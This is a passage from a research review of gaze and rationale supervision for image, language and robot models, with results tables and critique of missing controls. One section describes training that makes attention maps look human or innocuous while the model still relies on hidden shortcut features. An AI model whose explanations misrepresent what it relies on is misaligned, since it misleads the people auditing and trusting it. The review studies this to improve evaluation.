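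But it didn't remove the shortcut's effect. Behaviour cloning scored lower on the confounded version of every game. GABRIL did better than behaviour cloning on 14 of the 15 confounded games, but on 11 of them it still scored lower than behaviour cloning had on the ordinary version. In Qbert, for example, displaying the previous action cut behaviour cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, while GABRIL scored 5,840 with the same display.

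The test may also have been unusually favourable to gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues apparently added the display to the pictures after recording, in which case it could not have drawn the players' gaze. A driver can see a real dashboard light and may glance at it. The experiment also had no central or shuffled gaze maps as controls. If the display always appears in the same place, a fixed map that excludes that place might work as well as gaze.

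For the driving test, people drove for 71 minutes in the CARLA simulator, on 10 tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL raised the driving score over behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. These were the largest gains of any method tested, but the researchers trained only one policy per method, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The paper's headline figures of 179% for Atari and 76% for driving are much larger because they compare GABRIL's improvement with that of other methods.

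GABRIL isn't designed to address shortcuts that rely on changes between frames. A policy that sees several recent frames may infer the previous action from the movement between them and repeat it, even if no light displays that action. A map of where people looked in an image does little to prevent this.

### Predicting what people will do next

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) used gaze to train vision-language models on video from head-mounted cameras. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing in a three-second clip, and to predict from a five-second clip what the wearer would do in the next two seconds. Gaze seems well suited to prediction because people often look at an object before they reach for it.

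The training data came from about 33 hours of video with recorded gaze. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the reference descriptions. For each frame, Pani and Yang combined the gaze points from the preceding 200 milliseconds. They shifted earlier points to follow movement in the picture, and discarded them if the view had changed too much. They then added up the resulting map within each image patch, which gave a distribution G, and trained the model's attention A to match it:

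total loss = task loss + λ × Σ A × log(A/G)

A separate language model scored how close each output was in meaning to the reference description, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Prediction, no gaze | Prediction, gaze | Description, no gaze | Description, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 0.653 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.785 |
| Modified OpenFlamingo | 0.616 | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.730 |
| LaViLa Narrator | 0.603 | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.727 |
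| InternVL | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| OpenLLaVA | 0.587 | 0.677 | 0.654 | 0.703 |

On another collection of first-person videos, without further training, the gains were 0.05 to 0.09 for prediction and 0.03 to 0.06 for description. Pani and Yang also found that, of the ten patches with the most attention, the share within the area of human gaze rose from 42% to 68%. This shows that the alignment loss had its intended effect on attention in new videos, but it does not show that the change in attention caused the better predictions.

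Gaze-VLM also adds attention layers to the model, which could improve it even without gaze. In OpenFlamingo, adding these layers without the gaze loss raised the prediction score only from 0.653 to 0.670, so they explain little of the gain. Pani and Yang didn't try central, random or shuffled targets.

Pani and Yang did compare two targets made from real gaze. When each target used a single gaze point instead of 200 milliseconds of gaze, OpenFlamingo's prediction score was 0.651, no better than without gaze. The gain also disappeared for the other four models. Pani and Yang suggest that a single point can be recorded while the eye is moving, and that it confines attention to too small an area. The result is still surprising, because a fixation typically lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the two kinds of target should often mark nearly the same place. The benefit evidently depends on more than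 using real gaze.

They also had people check the models' outputs for invented objects or actions. These appeared in 41 of 200 outputs without gaze training and 28 of 200 with it, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

Gaze helped much less when the model had to describe an activity from one picture. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding*, report a score of 0.690 without gaze, 0.702 at λ = 10, 0.684 at λ = 100, and 0.662 at λ = 1,000. In the other study, λ = 100 was the best setting for video. A single picture doesn't show how gaze moves from one object to the next, which may be what makes gaze useful for prediction.

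### Two ways to measure disagreement with gaze

The formula in Gaze-VLM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(attention‖gaze). GazeAct, the robot study introduced in the first section, instead minimizes KL(gaze‖attention), the sum of G × log(G/A), which penalizes different errors.

Suppose a picture has three patches, which show a cup, a plate and a wall. People direct 0.49 of their gaze at the cup, 0.49 at the plate and 0.02 at the wall. The table compares a model that attends almost entirely to the cup with one that spreads its attention evenly.

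| Model's attention | Cup | Plate | Wall | KL(gaze‖attention) | KL(attention‖gaze) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the cup | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

GazeAct's loss is lower for the model that spreads its attention evenly, because it heavily penalizes neglecting the plate, where people looked. Gaze-VLM's loss is lower for the model that attends to the cup, because it heavily penalizes attention to the wall, where people hardly looked.

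KL(attention‖gaze) seems more suitable for a driving policy that might rely on a dashboard light, since it discourages attention to anything drivers ignored, but it also discourages attention to things they noticed in peripheral vision. KL(gaze‖attention) makes more sense for a robot that has to track both a cup and a plate, though it penalizes attention to irrelevant places less.

KL(attention‖gaze) is also very sensitive to how much the gaze map is smoothed. If the wall's share of gaze were 0.0001 instead of 0.02, with the rest split between the cup and the plate, the loss for evenly spread attention would rise from 0.68 to 2.43. With KL(gaze‖attention), it would rise only from 0.32 to 0.40. This may partly explain why single gaze points worked so badly in Gaze-VLM, though neither study tried both directions of the KL divergence on the same data.

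### GazeAct's robot experiments

For GazeAct, Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of 20 people operating a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen. The dataset contains 12,000 demonstrations, 300 for each of 40 tasks, in settings such as kitchens, hospitals and laboratories.

The operators saw one of three camera views at a time, but the policy receives all three. Software therefore estimated where each gaze point would appear in the other views, using depth measurements and matching visual details. In a check on 300 frames, its average error was 1.36 patches. In a separate check on five tasks, the transfer failed for about 21% of targets in the left wrist camera's view and 29% in the right wrist camera's view. The software replaced these targets with a blob in the centre of the picture, which doesn't show where the operator was looking.

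Pani and colleagues used the data to train π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They tested versions trained with and without the gaze loss on 18 tasks. Each task had 50 standard trials and 50 robustness trials, in which the researchers might move the objects, change the appearance of nearby objects, or add distracting ones.

| Trials | Without gaze | With gaze | Gain |
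|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 points |
| Robustness | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 points |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% | 10.5 points |

Success rose on every task, by between 3 points for hammering a nail and 25 points for placing a cup on a plate. Luck in individual trials is unlikely to explain such consistent gains. Results can also vary by chance between training runs, but Pani and colleagues don't report how much.

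The scene changes lowered success by 15.5 points without gaze and 16.5 points with it. Gaze therefore made the policy better at the tasks in general but didn't make it less sensitive to these changes. If it had helped mainly by removing shortcuts that stopped working in the altered scenes, the gain should have been larger in the robustness trials than in the original scenes.

The same loss also raised the success of OpenVLA, another robot model, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks.

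### Does the target have to be real gaze?

Pani and colleagues compared real gaze with other targets on six of the tasks. Uniform targets score every patch equally, central targets favour the middle of the picture, and predicted saliency targets use an existing network's estimates of where people would look.

| Target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Uniform | 49.5% |
| Central | 55.5% |
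| Predicted saliency | 67.2% |
| Real gaze | 73.5% |

This result is stronger than the one on VQA-CP, where random cues worked as well as human ones. Here the uninformative targets made the policy worse, so neither simply adding a loss nor a preference for the centre of the picture explains the gain.

Predicted saliency provided 7.7 of the 14 points gained with real gaze, and recording the operators' own gaze added the other 6.3. The predictor was developed to estimate human gaze in first-person video, so it can substitute for recording the operators' gaze, but it is not a control without human information.

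Pani and colleagues don't report a control with shuffled gaze, such as gaze from another demonstration of the same task. Shuffled gaze might preserve much of the benefit if the cup is usually in roughly the same place. A uniform target can't test this, and it also harms the policy by training it to attend equally to everything.

The result also depends heavily on λ. Setting it to ten times its best value lowered success to 58.0%, which cancelled the gain. The six tasks in this comparison gained 14 points at the best value, while the other 12 gained 8.8 on average. The smaller figure may better predict the gain on new tasks, because if the researchers chose λ by its results on the six tasks, that would have inflated the gain there. But they may have chosen it beforehand, since the same value had worked best in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, an earlier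 study by two of them.

### When gaze makes a robot worse

That earlier study used predicted gaze instead of recorded gaze. Average success across four groups of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. In LIBERO-Spatial, the group that tests spatial instructions, it rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Success improved on four of that group's ten tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on two. More than half of the group's average gain came from one task, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%.

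Adding gaze lowered the success rate for picking up a bowl from the top of a cookie box from 100% to 91.3%, and from a cabinet drawer from 80% to 73.3%. In one failed attempt, the policy attended to the cabinet handle instead of the bowl. The researchers suggest that a better gaze predictor could help, but their test of this idea had little success. After they adapted the predictor to the gaze of people watching the simulated videos, the success rates on the two tasks were 89.3% and 78.3%, still below those of the policy without gaze. The overall average was 94.8%, about the same as before.

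GazeAct's policy also improved on LIBERO-Spatial, from 57.9% to 69.6% with recorded gaze. But the earlier study's policy reached 85.9% without gaze, so GazeAct's gain was measured against a weak baseline. This doesn't mean that recorded gaze is worse, because the two studies used different models and possibly different camera views.

*Gaze Prompts*, by a different research group, tested the same kind of loss. The researchers recorded gaze with a virtual-reality headset during 1,200 demonstrations of six tasks, and trained three versions of a model called π0. The first used no gaze, and the second used KL(gaze‖attention) as an auxiliary loss. The third used the crosshair described in the first section, which marked recorded gaze in training and predicted gaze during use. Each version attempted each task 50 times.

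| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls of a given colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stacking cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clearing a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Folding a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Putting a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catching a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The attention loss helped on four tasks but did worse than no gaze on the two longest ones. The difference for clearing a table was only four attempts out of 50, which could easily be chance, but for folding a towel it was 11, which is less likely to be chance. The researchers kept the original study's λ, although they had changed the robot and the source of the gaze. Since a tenfold change in λ cancelled the benefit in GazeAct, a poorly suited value might explain the worse results on these two tasks.

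### Why the crosshair works better

The crosshair did better than the attention loss on all six tasks. It also has an advantage that the attention loss lacks, because it gives the policy fresh information at every step. The experiment with the rolling ball shows what kind of information matters. The researchers trained separate policies with crosshairs placed in different ways:

| Position of the crosshair | Success |
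|---|---|
| No crosshair | 14% |
| Random | 10% |
| Where the ball is now | 12% |
| Where a simple calculation expects the ball to be in 541 milliseconds | 38% |
| Where the predictor expects a person to look | 52% |

Marking the ball did not help, even though the ball is the relevant object, because the policy needed to know where the ball was going. On average, human operators looked near the point where they would intercept the ball 949 milliseconds before they began to move the arm, so their gaze shows what they plan to do as well as what is relevant. When clearing a table, they typically looked near the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it.

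A simple calculation of the ball's path achieved 24 of the 38 points gained with predicted gaze. The remaining difference is seven catches out of 50, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gaze predictor also receives three consecutive frames, while the policy apparently receives only the current one. Part of the crosshair's benefit on this task may therefore come from giving the policy information about the ball's motion. The policy could perhaps learn this without gaze if it also received the earlier frames.

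## Do explanations stay faithful after training them to look human?

When an ordinary model's heat map resembles a human importance map, that is some evidence that the model uses the same information as people, because training didn't reward the resemblance. An alignment loss does reward it, which weakens the evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) relates this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it directly.

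### Two ways to lower an alignment loss

Training can lower an alignment loss by changing what the model relies on, as developers intend, or by changing only the attention map. Suppose a film-review classifier has learned that one director's films usually get bad reviews. In a Transformer, each layer mixes information from other words into every word's vector. The lower layers can therefore copy information about the director's name into the vector for a word that people would mark as important, such as "incoherent". The top layer can then give nearly all its attention to "incoherent", which makes the map look right even though the model still relies on the name.

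*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that developers can train a model's attention weights to look innocuous while the model still uses the features those weights hide.

Ordinary alignment training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a Transformer to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with a loss that pulled its top-layer attention towards words from human rationales. They checked the model with DecompX and ALTI, two attribution methods that trace each word's contribution through all the layers and played no part in training. In another version, the alignment loss used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of every layer, and training forced that loss to a low value.

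The table shows how well each map separates the rationale words from the others, where guessing would score 50. The last two columns give F1 scores, averaged over 15 runs, on the kind of review used in training and on four other collections of reviews.

| Alignment loss | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | ALTI | F1, same kind | F1, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
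| On top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 64.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| On rollout, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

Applying the loss to top-layer attention more than doubled that attention map's score, but left the DecompX score unchanged and raised the ALTI score only a little. The model apparently learned to put more top-layer attention on the rationale words without relying on them much more. It still did slightly better on the other collections, mainly because fewer training runs produced a model that transferred badly.

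With the loss on rollout, every map moved towards the rationales, so the model probably relied more on the words people had marked. But its F1 scores fell on both kinds of review, perhaps because the remaining words also carry useful information. When Ferreira and colleagues instead added the rollout loss to the task loss in the usual way, without forcing that loss down, the maps hardly changed. They conclude that relying more on the words people mark doesn't seem to be what improves out-of-distribution performance.

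### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers usually score erasure tests of faithfulness in two ways. Both scores use p, the model's probability for the answer it originally gave:

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(only the top-ranked parts)

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(everything except the top-ranked parts)

If an explanation is faithful, the parts it ranks highest should support the answer on their own, which gives a low sufficiency score. Removing those parts should change the answer, which gives a high comprehensiveness score.

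Suppose a model gives the review "The plot was incoherent" a 90% probability of being negative, and its explanation ranks "incoherent" highest. If the probability is 85% for "incoherent" alone, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. If removing "incoherent" lowers the probability to 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The low sufficiency score and the high comprehensiveness score both support the explanation.

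The grass classifier from the first section gives the opposite result when its heat map highlights the cow. Sufficiency is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and comprehensiveness is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0. A map that highlighted the grass would have the ideal scores, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.96.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can each mislead on their own. A model that answers from the question alone has a perfect sufficiency score for any image region, because its answer never depends on the image. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) found that many predictions with good sufficiency scores had poor comprehensiveness scores.

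The model may also react to the removal itself, since a text with most of its words missing is unlike the training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) measured the sufficiency of human rationales for four language models on several tasks. On the whole, BERT became less confident in the correct label when given only the rationale, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, became more confident. The scores therefore partly reflect how each model handles fragments of text.

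Sufficiency was also a poor guide to which annotations are worth training on. Kamp and colleagues' results didn't confirm their expectation that attention supervision would help most where the rationales had good sufficiency scores. Supervision sometimes improved classification of texts from a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and models.

### When a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer

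Ying and colleagues used both scores to study about 4 million predictions by UpDn models on questions about computer-generated scenes. For each prediction, they measured how plausible and faithful the explanation was and checked whether the answer was correct.

Plausibility predicted correctness when explanations were faithful, but had essentially no relationship with it when they were unfaithful. Among answers with highly faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation was maximally plausible, compared with only about 12.5% when it was minimally plausible.

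This pattern makes sense because when a faithful map highlights the wrong object, the model did use that object and will usually give a wrong answer. An unfaithful map reveals little about what the model used, so it can look sensible beside a wrong answer or strange beside a correct one. However, the percentages come from the ends of fitted curves. The analysis also doesn't show that plausible explanations cause correct answers, since a difficult question could lead to both a poor map and a wrong answer.

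Comparing whole models by their average plausibility is much less informative, because average plausibility had a correlation of only 0.14 with accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.19. The next table shows how different kinds of training affected the explanations. Plausibility is measured as rank correlation with the human maps, and "random hiding" is the training without annotations that removes different regions each time.

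| Training | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Plausibility | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.80% | 0.288 | 0.347 | 0.476 |
| Random hiding | 39.08% | 0.173 | −0.053 | 0.225 |
| Alignment loss only | 41.61% | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.352 |
| VISFIS | 43.78% | 0.227 | −0.003 | 0.295 |

The alignment loss trained a gradient-based map, but it also raised the plausibility of explanations made by showing the model one region at a time.

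The effect of this training on faithfulness is unclear, because sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness got worse. Hiding random regions during training changed both scores in the same directions, and by more, without using any human data. A model trained with missing regions loses less confidence when regions are removed, which improves sufficiency and worsens comprehensiveness even if the explanations are no better. Ying and colleagues conclude that supervision generally didn't make the models easier to explain. The exception was a version trained to answer from the relevant regions and to be uncertain without them, which scored −0.052 on sufficiency and 0.372 on comprehensiveness.

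The study's three measures of evidence use were much weaker predictors of out-of-distribution accuracy than in-distribution accuracy was. Across about 100 models, out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy when only the relevant regions were visible, 0.16 with the stability of answers when irrelevant regions changed, and 0.02 with confidence when only irrelevant regions were visible.

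Ying and colleagues therefore advise against using these measures to predict robustness. But the robustness test may be part of the problem. If models can still guess many answers after the answer statistics change, a measure of sound reasoning is unlikely to predict their scores.

### Measuring grounding without a heat map

Reich, Putze and Schultz avoid explanation methods with a measure called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). The model answers each question once with all the detected objects, once with only the relevant ones, and once with only the irrelevant ones. Its answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. FPVG is the percentage of questions that meet both conditions.

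Suppose a model answers that some bananas are green. Its answer is well grounded if it still answers "green" when it receives only the bananas, but "brown" when it receives only the wall and the table. A model that always answers "yellow" fails this test because its answer stays the same without the bananas. A well-grounded answer can still be wrong, since a model can use the right object and misidentify it.

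Changing only the heat map cannot raise a model's FPVG score, because the score depends on the model's answers and on annotations of the relevant objects. Mistakes in those annotations do affect it. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a footballer's shirt, and only one player is marked as relevant. After that player is removed, a model that reads the colour from his teammates' shirts keeps its answer and counts as poorly grounded.

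On GQA, Reich and colleagues measured an FPVG of 25.4% for UpDn, 26.0% with HINT and 32.6% with VISFIS. Accuracy, in the same order, was 55.5%, 55.6% and 57.1%. High accuracy didn't require good grounding. OSCAR+, a Transformer pretrained on several collections of images and text, answered 70.5% of questions correctly but had an FPVG of only 26.4%. UpDn, using the same image features, answered 65.2% correctly and had an FPVG of 33.2%.

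Grounding mattered more when the answer statistics changed. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn correctly answered about 57% of well-grounded questions and 53% of poorly grounded ones in distribution, but about 44% and 30% out of distribution.

Reich and Schultz later measured FPVG for models trained on corrected input, in which the relevant objects were present and correctly named. The table shows how many points each method added to FPVG and accuracy on out-of-distribution questions with complete input, compared with the same training without that method.

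| Method | GQA, FPVG | GQA, accuracy | VQA-HAT, FPVG | VQA-HAT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alignment | +4.2 | +3.6 | +6.2 | −1.9 |
| HINT | +2.1 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| VISFIS | +5.6 | +6.3 | +12.0 | +0.1 |

On GQA, grounding and accuracy improved together. On VQA-HAT, VISFIS raised FPVG from 21.4% to 33.5% but left accuracy almost unchanged. Attention alignment also improved grounding, but average accuracy fell slightly. The smaller changes on VQA-HAT are well within the variation between training runs.

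The attention alignment result shows that supervising attention weights can change a model's behaviour as well as its attention map. Ferreira and colleagues found little sign of behavioural change in text, possibly because the architectures differ. All image information in UpDn passes through a single attention step, so no lower attention layers can mix the regions beforehand.

The large gain for VISFIS should be interpreted more cautiously, because FPVG measures almost the same behaviour that VISFIS's sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train.

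Better grounding may also leave accuracy unchanged because, as Reich and Schultz argue, a model must also reason correctly about what it finds. On the shifted VQA-HAT test, an ordinary UpDn model was wrong on more than half of the questions where it was well grounded, compared with about 36% on GQA. VQA-HAT questions often require common sense, which a model doesn't learn from a map of relevant regions.

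### A comparison on planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues measured robustness, shortcut use, plausibility and faithfulness on the same image classifiers. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with each type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images, but no more often than chance in the shifted test. They used the outline of the clothing as the human importance map.

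They tested the four VISFIS objectives separately. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised average accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 points. It helped most against the square and the background, which the outline can separate from the clothing, and less against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

The two losses that act on attributions increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even that gain may be an overestimate, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each loss and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to produce a small gain even when a loss has no effect.

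The plausibility gains carried over only partly to other explanation methods. The losses acted on input gradients, and two related gradient methods showed similar improvements. Three methods based on hiding parts of the image and observing the output showed smaller and less consistent improvements.

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and compared how long the classifier kept its original answer. Supervision had no consistent effect on this score. In one case, where the square matched the label in 95% of training images, the full set of VISFIS objectives made the classifier more accurate and less dependent on the square, and made its explanations more plausible. But faithfulness fell, apparently because the explanation map shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier's behaviour did.

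Suppose training halves the classifier's dependence on the square but removes the square from the map almost completely. The classifier has improved, but by less than the map suggests. The original map was more faithful, though less reassuring, because it highlighted the square.

The images in this experiment are artificial and their outlines are exact, so the results may not carry over to human gaze. Dembinsky and colleagues also didn't train with random outlines, which would have shown how much of each effect depends on marking the right region.

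### The risk of unwarranted trust

An exaggerated map matters most when someone uses it to decide whether to rely on a model. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how HINT affects this judgement by comparing two image captioning models, one trained with HINT and one without. They showed 42 online workers a photo, its correct caption and a heat map from each model for one word of the caption, and asked which model seemed more reasonable. In 1,000 responses, the workers preferred the HINT model 49.9% of the time and the original model 33.1% of the time.

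Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT makes the model more trustworthy, but their study measured how trustworthy the maps looked. To keep accuracy from influencing the answers, they had both models explain the correct caption, regardless of what each would have written. Participants therefore saw no captioning mistakes and could not learn whether a sensible map went with a sensible caption. HINT had hardly changed the quality of the captions.

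A smaller study of attention maps in visual question answering had a similar result: 31% of responses favoured the HINT model and 16.5% favoured the original. HINT had also raised accuracy on that task, so some extra trust may have been justified, but Shrestha and colleagues later matched the accuracy gain with random cues.

An alignment loss trains maps to match what people consider relevant, so we should expect people to prefer the results. But the maps may also lead them to stop checking the model. Ying and colleagues warn that explanations resembling human ones can cause unwarranted trust in this way. A more useful study would ask participants to use the maps to identify the model's wrong answers, and test whether HINT made them better at it.

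### What an adequate test would include

To show that a gaze loss worked, most studies report only that attention moved closer to gaze, as Gaze-VLM does. The blurred-chart experiment by Salamatian and colleagues comes closer to showing what a model relies on. A fuller test of whether supervision improves a model's explanations would have four parts:

1. Researchers train the same model without an alignment loss, with human maps, with random scores and with human maps recorded for other inputs. Every version gets the same amount of tuning, on data that the final test doesn't use.
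2. They compute explanations with a method that training didn't use, preferably one that takes the whole network into account. If only the trained map looks more human, the model has probably learned to satisfy the loss without changing what it relies on.
3. They remove the parts that each explanation ranks highest, and compare the effect with removing equally large parts at random. All versions should have practised with randomly hidden parts, so that none is more easily disturbed by the removal itself.
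4. They remove or edit the parts that people marked, and any known shortcut, to see whether the model now uses the right evidence.

Suppose that when a model is trained without an alignment loss, removing the regions people marked lowers the probability of its answer by 20 points. If the drop is 45 points after training with human maps and 22 after training with random scores, the human maps have made the model rely more on those regions. If the drop is about 45 points in both cases, the extra loss caused the change, regardless of what the maps contained. If the drop stays near 20 points but the heat map now looks human, training has changed the explanation but not the model's use of the evidence.
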